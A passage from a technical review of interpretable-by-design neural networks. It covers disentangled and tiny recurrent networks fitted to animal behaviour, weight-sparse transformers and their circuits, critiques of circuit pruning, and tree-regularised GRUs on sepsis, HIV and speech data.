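to the training objective, multiplied by a constant β. If m = 0 and s = 1, the cost is zero and only noise comes out, so the bottleneck is closed. If m = 1 and s = 0.1, a value of 1 passes almost unchanged and costs about 2.3. Training therefore opens a bottleneck only if the information improves the predictions enough to justify the cost.

This also discourages mixed variables. Updating one of two independent counters requires no information about the other. If the network instead stores their sum and difference, each update generally needs both variables, so two more bottlenecks have to stay open.

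For a task with two inputs, such as the last choice and the last reward, there are 40 bottlenecks: five for the variables and seven for each of the five update networks. A reader can quickly see which variables exist and what affects them. The individual weights inside the update networks have no meaning of their own, so to understand an update rule, the reader plots the new value of a variable against its old value for each combination of choice and reward. The method combines interpretability by design with some post-hoc analysis. This works well as long as each rule depends on few enough things to plot.

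### Recovering known rules

Miller and colleagues first simulated choices from learning rules that they knew. In their main task, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right and sometimes receives a reward, while the chances of reward slowly drift. One simulated agent used Q-learning, which keeps a value for each side and updates only the side just chosen:

new Q = 0.7 · old Q + 0.3 · reward

After training on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices, the network had two open variables that closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding side.

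A second agent kept one average of rewards from both sides and a separate preference between left and right, which changed according to whether a reward was above or below that average. The network again learned two variables. One variable's update depended only on the reward, while the other's depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable, as in the true rule. In a different task, the agent counts clicks on its left and right and stops when the difference reaches a limit. For this task, the network learned a single counter with a limit.

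The result depends on β. Miller and colleagues trained three networks at each of nine values, from 0.00001 to 0.1. Networks trained with strong penalties had structures that were too simple and predicted worse, while those trained with weak penalties kept unnecessary bottlenecks open. At intermediate values, the simplest networks that still predicted well had the right structure for all three agents. This is good evidence that the method works when a short rule generated the data and there are hundreds of thousands of examples.

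### Networks fitted to rats

Real animals are a harder test because nobody knows how they actually choose. For 20 rats that performed the same choice task, the best existing model had three parts: a fast reward-seeking one, a slower one that repeats earlier choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The disentangled RNN predicted new sessions about as well as this model with β = 0.003 and slightly better with β = 0.001, where it performed about as well as a tuned LSTM.

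Miller and colleagues show three networks for one of the rats. At β = 0.03, the network has a single variable, which combines seeking rewards with repeating choices. At β = 0.01, it adds a slower variable for repetition alone. At β = 0.003, a third, very slow variable appears and changes how the other two update. In the human-built model, the slow part affects only the choice. The network's version might be a real discovery about the rat, or one of several rules that predict its choices equally well. Miller and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot settle this, and that the network supplies hypotheses for new experiments.

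In rats that count clicks, some of the networks learned a counter that slowly leaks and a second variable that drops after every click, briefly weakening the effect of the next ones. Existing models of this task already include similar adaptation. Liu (2024) applies the method to monkeys playing a competitive game, where a standard Q-learning model with forgetting only partly explains their choices. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends it to people learning a more complex task with a hidden structure.

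A network with n variables and two inputs has n + n(n + 2) bottlenecks, so one with 100 variables would have 10,300. Even if most were closed, an update that depended on five or six variables would no longer fit in a readable plot. Miller and colleagues expect considerably more complex tasks to require prohibitively large data sets.

### Ordinary networks with very few units

A simpler way to limit interactions is to use very few units. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted GRUs with one to four units to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. These networks outperformed more than 30 established models of learning at predicting the choices, and larger networks gave no significant improvement. The tiny networks have more parameters than the established models (about 40 to 80 for one or two units, compared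 with 2 to 10) but just as few variables to follow.

A network with one unit describes the animal's current preference with a single number. Ji-An and colleagues plot how much this number changes after each kind of trial, depending on where it started. For one monkey, a missing reward moved the preference back towards indifference, as in Q-learning. The plotted lines were curved, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

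A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices showed another pattern missing from the established models. When a choice went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the alternative instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a Q-learning model, which then predicted better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is a convincing test of an interpretation of a network, because the explanation has to make good predictions on its own.

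A small network does not always keep its variables in separate units. When Miller and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs on their simulated agents, the networks often recovered the two values of the Q-learning agent. For the other two agents, the networks predicted nearly as well as larger ones, but each unit's update depended on both units and all inputs. Miller and colleagues add that Ji-An and colleagues changed the standard GRU in ways that may reduce this mixing. On the rats' left-right choices, GRUs with more than two units predicted somewhat better, so two units did not capture everything in that data.

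Tiny networks need a lot of data too, and required 500 to 3,000 choices per animal to beat the established models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 in one task by training a large network on data from all the animals, then training a small one to match the large network's probabilities for each animal.

Ji-An and colleagues used the same technique for three human tasks, with 150 to 200 choices per person and up to six possible actions. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted these choices best, although networks with two to four units still beat established models with the same number of variables. The kind of plot used for the monkeys only works for one or two variables, so the team summarised networks with more variables using a linear regression of each change in preference on the current preferences. This gives a few readable coefficients per person, but a straight-line fit cannot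 show a curved effect such as the monkey's changing rate of learning.

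## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The networks that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to animals' choices are readable because they have very few units. Gao and colleagues instead trained language models with thousands of units, each of which has only a few connections.

These models are transformers, so each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) has its own vector, and no hidden state passes from one step to the next. The vectors of all earlier tokens stay available, and every layer adds something to the vector at each position. The entries of these running totals are the residual channels. In an attention layer, each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the vector at every position. At position t, it then averages the values so far:

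```
weight on position s:   a_s = exp(q_t · k_s) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r)
output at position t:   Σ_s a_s v_s
```

The head copies information from the positions whose keys best match the current query. The MLP layers between attention layers work on each position separately. Each MLP neuron reads from the residual channels, applies an activation function and writes the result back. With 2,048 channels, a neuron in an ordinary transformer has 4,096 read and write connections. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, it has about four on average.

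### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their models on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4. Most of the models have eight layers and take up to 256 tokens as input. After every training step, the researchers kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept the same share of entries in every matrix. This share started at 100% and usually reached its final value halfway through training. For the sparsest models, the final value was about 1 in 1,000.

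A deleted weight can come back, because each training step still computes an update for every weight. But it starts from zero each time, so it survives only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the procedure keeps.

The activations are only mildly sparse. Wherever a layer reads or writes, the network keeps the quarter of values with the largest magnitude. Making the activations sparser worsened the tradeoff between prediction and circuit size.

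The one component that stays dense is a table with an entry for every pair of the 2,048 possible tokens, about 4.2 million in all. It adds a score for each possible next token that depends only on the latest token. Like an HMM's transition table, it is large but easy to explain, and it means that the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other.

Lobacheva and colleagues removed weights from LSTMs to make the networks smaller. Gao and colleagues instead held the number of non-zero weights constant and made the network wider, so that each unit had fewer connections. They also tried a smooth penalty that learns which weights to switch off, but its loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

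### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the variable's name should be followed by `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

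For each task, the researchers search for the smallest circuit that still does well. A circuit consists of nodes and the edges between them, which are non-zero weights. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has a switch that is on when a trained number is positive, and the same switches apply to all texts and positions. A switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on.

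A node that is off is held at its average activation over the training text, a method known as mean-ablation. The search targets a task loss of 0.15, at which the correct continuation gets a geometric mean probability of 86%. The measure of interpretability is then the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuit's nodes are necessary as well as sufficient.

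However, counting edges favours sparse networks. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them and a sparse one may have a dozen, even when both use the same nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports this effect in image models. Removing weights from a trained vision transformer left circuits with far fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer, and the circuits had as many nodes as before.

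Models trained with sparse weights do seem to have smaller circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models of English stories and counted nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

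### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser at the same width gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, since there are more possible places for those weights. Training on more text also lowers the loss, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered weights do not form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else.

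In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a terrible drawback and accepts it only because weight sparsity guarantees that few units interact. Gao and colleagues think the method is unlikely ever to be used to train the most capable models directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the size limit and the inefficiency as open problems.

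### The quote-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks whose circuits looked simple. Each circuit took about one researcher-day. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

An early MLP layer produces two signals. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, with a constant positive query. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

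Suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. With four other tokens in the text, the opening mark gets an attention weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 4) = 0.99, so the output is 0.99 or −0.99. With 200 other tokens, the attention weight falls to 0.67, but the output still has the right sign.

This mechanism would fail if the text also contained an earlier string with the other kind of mark. Both opening marks would get the same weight, so their values, 1 and −1, would cancel. The full model may have other parts that handle such texts. Gao and colleagues claim the mechanism only for the texts in their task.

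They tested the query more widely than the other parts, on all kinds of training text. Fixing it at a constant value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The query is therefore nearly constant.

### The bracket counter

A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. The token for an opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head has a query of almost zero, so it gives every position about the same weight and averages the detector's output over the whole text so far. It writes this average to a residual channel that represents nesting depth. Another head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two brackets if it is high enough.

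The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. In 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the circuit can distinguish a flat list from a nested one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit misclassifies it as flat. If a comment before a flat list of 20 tokens contains a stray opening bracket, the average is 0.10 and the circuit misclassifies the list as nested.

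Gao and colleagues tested the full, unpruned model for both predicted mistakes, and it made them. On long lists, its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. This is the best evidence for any of their circuits, because the description predicted errors that nobody had used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way, but long lists could cause errors for other reasons.

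Foerster and colleagues' linear network solved a similar task without this weakness. It moved a 1 up or down by one place at every bracket, so tokens between brackets had no effect. The transformer carries no counter from token to token and has to compute the depth from the whole text at each position.

The simplified diagram of the bracket counter has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits a later layer that amplifies the depth signal. Gao and colleagues removed this layer and scaled up the signal by hand to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, though they checked that the layer mostly repeats what the channel already contains.

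Someone who starts from the weights, without a task in mind, sees every connection these parts have, including those the circuits don't use. The main components of the quote-closing circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main channels of the bracket counter have 283 edges, and the parts missing from the short description add another 1,217. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position. This circuit's channels have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could find the quote-closing circuit from the weights alone, but they doubt it for the other two.

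### Does the circuit match the full model?

Mean-ablation can put a network into a state that never normally occurs. For example, a node that is 1 half the time and −1 the other half would be frozen at its average of 0, a value it never takes. Freezing the node also removes variation that the rest of the network may normally have to handle. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values they take on other texts, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

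For each model and task, Gao and colleagues made 256 pruning runs with different settings, then rescaled the output scores to fit the task. A search this powerful could put together a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model does not.

Drori shows that pruning can find an accurate circuit for a task even when the full model is very unlikely to contain a mechanism for it. In one experiment, the model had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, a deliberately nonsensical task. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes, and this difference in size is some reassurance.

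Nodes also played different roles in the full and pruned models. One node was negative at female names in the pruned model but positive at male names in the full model. In another circuit, the full model's attention head attended to the name, whereas the pruned version attended equally to every word. The pruned version still worked because pruning had kept only values that were close to zero everywhere except at names.

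The most telling experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In the texts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability. Those circuits relied on the second person's gender, although the full model evidently did not.

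Drori set the deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with them even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Normalisation was a further problem, because transformers rescale the residual channels before reading them, which amplifies whatever signal remains after pruning has removed most of it. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

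These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori also concludes. They leave the 16-fold figure uncertain, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a method that reliably finds what the full model does. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, and accepting a circuit only if it works for every choice. This would make it less likely that a circuit passes only because the deleted nodes cancel one another out.

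*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an 11-neuron circuit that predicts the word "eat" from signs that a character is hungry. When all other neurons are set to zero, the circuit scores 0.95 for reproducing the full model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect. That score alone cannot show that the neurons play the same roles in the full model.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem when they test single weights, because they leave the rest of the network intact. For each deleted weight, a language model writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the tokens in the text where the weight matters.

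To score a function, they delete the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function is true. Recovery is the share of the resulting rise in loss that this undoes. The inverse is the share undone when they restore the weight only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it must be at least 0.75. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". Deleting it raises the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undoes the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

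A function that is true everywhere would recover all the damage without explaining anything, so a function may be true for at most half of the tokens. This rule also limits random functions to a score of about 0.5. For example, a function that is true at a random 30% of tokens recovers about 30% of the damage and leaves 70% for the inverse, so it scores 0.3.

Choosing the best of 100 functions can still favour one that scored well by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each chosen function on ten new stretches of text. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score reaches 0.75 and falls outside a null range. This range is wider for weights whose scores vary more between stretches. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

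| Model | Same text | One new stretch | Robust over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, English stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, English stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter. The absolute numbers are less certain. The rates changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The samples also come only from MLP layers.

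Most non-zero weights fail the test even in the sparse models. Some have an effect too small to distinguish from noise. Among weights with a larger effect, about a quarter passed. Some of the rest may have a role that a short function cannot express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. A weight whose role depends on something further back would still fail.

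A neuron's individual weights can reveal more than its overall label. In the sparse story model, one neuron is most active at verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined 20 of its 86 incoming weights. Some raise its activity at verbs of speech, and others lower it at "thought" and "believed", "would" and "could", or commas and full stops. Not all of these weights pass the test individually, but together they suggest how the neuron separates speech from thought.

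### Applying the idea to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, it would be useful if they could explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training requires accurate translations. It also requires mixed runs, which start in one model and switch to the other at some layer, to match the dense model's predictions.

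Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, one channel holds the type of quotation mark. They changed it from "double" to "single", translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that marks lines which should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The channels therefore correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output. But two successful edits do not show that the dense model computes the quotation type by the same steps as the sparse one, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

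*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works directly on the dense model's weights. It approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist partly of zeros. Column i of A and row i of B form a new unit between input and output. The column sets which inputs the unit reads, and the row sets where it writes. Together, A and B can have far fewer non-zero weights than W. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 1 has 10,000 non-zero weights, but a single unit that adds up all the inputs and sends the sum to all the outputs needs only 200.

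The method looks for matrices A and B, with a fixed number of non-zero entries, that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over typical inputs h. It alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. For one matrix of GPT-2 Small, it needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach a close approximation, while methods that train a separate replacement needed about a million. On four tasks, the resulting circuits also had fewer edges than those of the other methods. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

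They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. After some further training of the non-zero entries, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights. The decomposition used less than 1% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. The comparison is also weak evidence about the networks of Gao and colleagues, because only about 68% of the weights in this sparse model were zero and its activations were not sparse.

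The units are much harder to read than those in the quote-closing circuit. Yan and colleagues list 9,208 units for twelve matrices of GPT-2 Small, or about 767 per matrix. Each matrix has 2.36 million weights. If its units had half that many non-zero entries in total, as in their main comparison, each unit would have about 1,500 edges on average. Of the six units they inspected from a circuit for comparing numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. As with a learned dictionary, a different starting point or different text can also produce a different set of units.

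### A proposal for recurrent networks made of logic gates

*Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* proposes an even stricter design, in which the language model is a recurrent network where every weight is −1, 0 or 1, most weights are 0, and every unit is either on or off. (The post probably dates from 2022, since a commenter calls a superposition paper from that year new.) Each unit then works like a small logic circuit, and the whole network is a finite-state machine. Existing programs can simplify such logic, and others, called SAT solvers, can prove that no input will ever produce a particular result.

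The two-unit network for quotation marks at the beginning is of this kind. If d stands for u − v, which is always 0 or 1, then the rule for u is "d or x" and the rule for v is "d and x". Together these simplify to the single rule that d changes whenever x is 1. So the logic alone reduces two units without clear meanings to one bit that means "inside a quotation".

It is very unclear whether this would work for a language model. A network with 100 on-off units has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the author concedes that SAT solvers may struggle with millions of connections. The author hopes that a sufficiently sparse network would split into separate modules, but admits to having only a vague intuition for this. Training is also difficult, because a unit that jumps between on and off has no useful gradient. The usual approach is to train with ordinary numbers and round them afterwards. Naive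 rounding greatly reduces accuracy, but rounding gradually during training can limit the drop. One commenter expects that such a network would need many more neurons and would be no easier to interpret, and another guesses that it might need 10,000 times as many weights.

The sparse transformers provide some evidence on whether on-off units would be enough. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in their circuits with one of two values, and the circuits still worked on many tasks, although the results were noisy. The depth signal in the bracket counter needs three values, for positions outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list, which two on-off units could store. Some attention keys grow steadily along the text, and storing their values would take many more units.

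The proposal's author thought it was unlikely to succeed but intended to try, and was already working on the tools. In the discussion, the author hoped to have data within a few months on how many more neurons such a network would need. Neither the post nor the discussion reports a finished model.

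## Training a recurrent network to agree with a small decision tree

A circuit in a sparse transformer covers one narrow task, and finding it takes a separate search. Wu and colleagues aimed directly at simulatability in a 2017 paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2018. Their method, tree regularisation, trains a recurrent network to make predictions that a small decision tree can reproduce. The network's weights remain unreadable, but a person can work through the tree instead, which takes a few yes-or-no tests.

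### Why few weights are not enough

The usual penalties act on the weights. An L1 penalty is the lasso used in the sparse LSTMs, and an L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Wu and colleagues argue that such penalties may make a network easier to interpret but don't guarantee it. Knowing which inputs matter is not enough to simulate a prediction. A recurrent network also applies its weights again at every step, so although the film-review classifier with four neurons has at most 30 weights in its varying gates, a 200-word review can still take 6,000 multiplications.

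In the demonstration, a network learns to classify points in a square as above or below a parabola. The performance measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary until the predictions were poor. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps. Among networks that a very small tree could imitate, those trained with the tree penalty had the highest AUC.

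This comparison favours tree regularisation because it measures all three penalties by tree size, which only tree regularisation is designed to reduce. Some easy rules also need large trees. "Predict yes if x + y is above 1" takes one addition and one comparison, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. The experiments therefore show that L1 penalties do not lead to small trees, but not that the resulting networks are too hard for a person to follow.

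### The training loop

Write W for all the network's weights and Ω(W) for the average path length of the tree that imitates it. Training repeats these steps:

```
1. run the network on the training data and turn each prediction into yes or no
2. fit a decision tree that gives these answers from the inputs, and prune it
3. average the number of tests the tree applies per example: this is Ω(W)
4. train a second network, the surrogate, to estimate Ω(W) from W
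5. change W to lower: prediction loss + λ · estimated Ω(W)
```

The tree learns from the network's predictions, whether or not they are correct. Pruning removes branches that don't help on separate validation data. Each leaf must also contain a minimum number of examples, for instance 1,000 in the medical tasks.

The surrogate is necessary because Ω(W) has no useful slope. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every answer, and therefore the tree, unchanged, but when an answer does flip, the tree can change abruptly. The surrogate is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 25 units, so its estimate changes smoothly with W and gradient descent can lower it. It trains on weight vectors paired with their true path lengths, mostly from recent epochs (passes through the data), because older weights are a poor guide to the current network. Wu and colleagues add random weight vectors and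 weights from separately trained networks to get enough examples.

In their medical models, the surrogate is larger than the network it serves, although they expect it to be much smaller. A GRU with 100 units has 41,400 weights in the sepsis task, and the surrogate takes all of them as inputs, so it has more than a million weights of its own. It learns these from about a hundred recent examples plus the added ones.

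The extra training time depends on how often the surrogate needs retraining. For a ten-unit GRU on speech, an epoch took 2,117 seconds without the tree penalty and 3,977 with surrogate training. On the sepsis data, the times were 822 and 2,015 seconds. Retraining the surrogate only every 25th epoch lowers the average to about 2,191 seconds for speech and 870 for sepsis, which is 4% and 6% more than without the penalty.

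### Path length in a small tree

The synthetic task has 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. One HMM with five states, the signal, produces features x[0] to x[6], and an unrelated HMM produces x[7] to x[13] as noise. The correct label is 1 when the signal HMM is in state 1 and x[0] is 1. In the 2021 journal version of their work, Wu and colleagues print the tree for a GRU trained with λ = 1,000:

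| Path through the tree | Answer | Steps in the data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| x[0] = 0 | no | 2,546 | 1 |
| x[0] = 1, x[3] = 0 | no | 1,744 | 2 |
| x[0] = 1, x[3] = 1, x[4] = 0 | yes | 587 | 3 |
| x[0] = 1, x[3] = 1, x[4] = 1 | no | 123 | 3 |

The average path length is (2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3)/5,000 = 1.63 tests.

Wu and colleagues write that this tree recovers the true process, but it misses half of the positive cases, because x[3] is on only half the time in state 1 and the tree answers no whenever x[3] is off. The transition and emission tables imply that the tree is right at about 90% of steps in the long run, compared with 85% for always answering no. No rule that uses only the current step could do better, because when x[3] is off, the chance that the signal HMM is in state 1 is never above about 32%.

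### A tree with no memory

The tree has 5,000 cases, one for each step, and the sepsis trees likewise have one case per hour. The tree that stands in for the network tests only the features of the current step, while the network uses the whole sequence so far.

In the synthetic task, x[6] is on only in state 5, and the process needs at least four steps to get from state 5 to state 1. Suppose x[6] was on three steps ago, and now x[0] and x[3] are on and x[4] is off. The process must be in state 2, because x[3] is on only in states 1 and 2 and three steps are too few to reach state 1. The correct answer is therefore no, but the tree outputs yes. A network can get this right by remembering x[6], which is impossible for any tree that sees only the current input.

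This limitation matters more because the training objective penalises only the tree's path length, not its disagreement with the network. For example, a network might receive a random bit at each step and output the previous one. The current bit doesn't help predict the output, so pruning would leave a tree with hardly any tests, and the network would incur almost no penalty even though the tree agreed with it only about half the time. A person could easily simulate this network by remembering one bit, but the path length is low because the tree fails to predict the output, not because the network is easy to simulate.

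The tree can use the past if the inputs already summarise it. The HIV data include each patient's viral load at the start of treatment and the number of earlier treatments, and the tree for poor adherence to medication tests both. The tree could also be given several past inputs, like Krakovna's trees for single LSTM units, which take the ten preceding characters as input. But this multiplies the number of features, and the inputs would still not cover a memory that reaches back hundreds of steps.

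### Results on sepsis, HIV and speech

Wu and colleagues tested GRUs on three real data sets. The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 measurements per hour and five outcomes, such as death in hospital or use of a ventilator. The HIV data cover 53,236 patients at intervals of four to six months, with 40 features and 15 outcomes. In the speech task, the network must use 26 acoustic features to decide at each moment whether the sound is a stop, such as "b" or "g".

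The path lengths in the results tables can't be the average number of tests a person has to do to follow a tree. On the synthetic task they go up to 37, although no path can usefully test more than 14 yes-or-no features. The printed sepsis trees for λ = 2,000 need on average 3.1 tests for death in hospital, 2.3 for death within 90 days, 1.8 for ventilation and 1.2 for the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. These add up to 8.4, but the results table gives 48.2 for all five outcomes. The appendix at one point calls the measure "node count", so the code may have counted something other than tests. The reported lengths are still useful for comparing the sizes of trees.

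The following table gives AUC with the reported length in brackets. The lengths for sepsis are totals over the five outcomes. The last row is the hybrid of a GRU and an HMM described below.

| Model | Speech | Sepsis, ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.775 (23.5) | 0.824 (32.5) |
| Standalone decision tree | 0.867 (59.2) | 0.851 (76.2) |
| HMM, 25 states | 0.913 (57.6) | 0.809 (63.4) |
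| GRU, no tree penalty | 0.962 (69.0) | 0.878 (94.2) |
| GRU, mild penalty (λ = 10; 70) | 0.929 (46.7) | 0.881 (61.0) |
| GRU, strong penalty (λ = 500; 2,000) | 0.900 (28.4) | 0.834 (48.2) |
| GRU, very strong penalty (λ = 1,000; 5,000) | 0.708 (17.2) | 0.675 (26.1) |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 7,000 | 0.929 (10.1) | 0.881 (27.8) |

On ventilation, a mild penalty shortens the reported length by a third without lowering AUC. On speech, every reduction in length makes the predictions worse, and the GRU with a length of 28.4 predicts slightly worse than a plain HMM. On both tasks, the predictions collapse when the penalty is too strong.

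Wu and colleagues also compare the penalties at equal path length, and by this measure, which they chose, the tree penalty consistently gives a higher AUC than L1 and L2. On sepsis, the gain is 0.05 to 0.1 at lengths of 2 to 10. On speech, it is the same size at lengths of 20 to 30. When the HIV network predicts whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells will fall below 200, the gain is 0.03 to 0.15. In the synthetic task, the tree penalty reaches an AUC of about 0.9 at a length of 10, while the other two reach that level only at lengths above 25.

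### How often the tree and the network agree

Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. It was 81–93% on sepsis, 84–93% on HIV and 85% on speech. Wu and colleagues do not want it to reach 100%, because the network should be free to do better than the tree on difficult cases. But a person who follows the tree will then misunderstand the network in those cases, and cannot tell from the tree which cases they are.

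High agreement is also easy when a network nearly always gives the same answer. The case counts in the printed trees show how often their networks gave the commoner answer:

| Outcome | Reported fidelity | Share of the network's commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic task | 88% | 88% |
| Death in hospital | 81% | 65% |
| Death within 90 days | 88% | 94% |
| Ventilation | 90% | 85% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 93% | 98% |

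The comparison is rough because the two columns come from networks of different sizes and the second describes training data. Even so, a fidelity of 93% is unimpressive if a tree with no tests might reach 98%.

The case counts in the printed trees imply higher fidelity than the reported figures. By these counts, the trees agree with their networks on 98 to 99% of training hours for the four sepsis outcomes and on every step of the synthetic task. Wu and colleagues do not state which penalty strength the reported fidelities are for, which may explain the difference. If the counts are right, these networks' yes-or-no answers hardly ever depend on anything before the current step. The penalty may not have caused this, since the synthetic network with a very weak penalty (λ = 1) also matches its tree at every step. Memory of earlier steps may still affect the exact probabilities, and therefore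 the AUC.

The results tables report the network's AUC but the tree's path length. If a network is right in 90% of cases and its tree agrees with it in 85%, the tree could be right in anything from 75% to 95%. Wu and colleagues conclude that standalone trees are noticeably less accurate than regularised networks at the same path length. But someone who will only ever use a tree needs to compare the standalone tree with the tree that imitates the network, and fidelity alone doesn't determine which of those predicts better.

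### A network that corrects an HMM

The GRU-HMM leaves as much of the prediction as possible to an HMM. A logistic regression on the HMM's belief first predicts the outcome, and a jointly trained GRU corrects the errors. The tree penalty applies only to the GRU's output. When the path length is zero, the HMM predicts alone.

This design suits the synthetic task especially well. The HMM can track whether the process is in state 1, which takes memory. The label also depends on x[0], but x[0] is on half the time in every state, so it provides the HMM with no information about the state. The GRU only has to supply this feature. The hybrid has an AUC of 0.954 at a reported length of 1.9, compared with 0.936 for the HMM alone. A GRU without an HMM has an AUC of only 0.828 at a length of 3.4.

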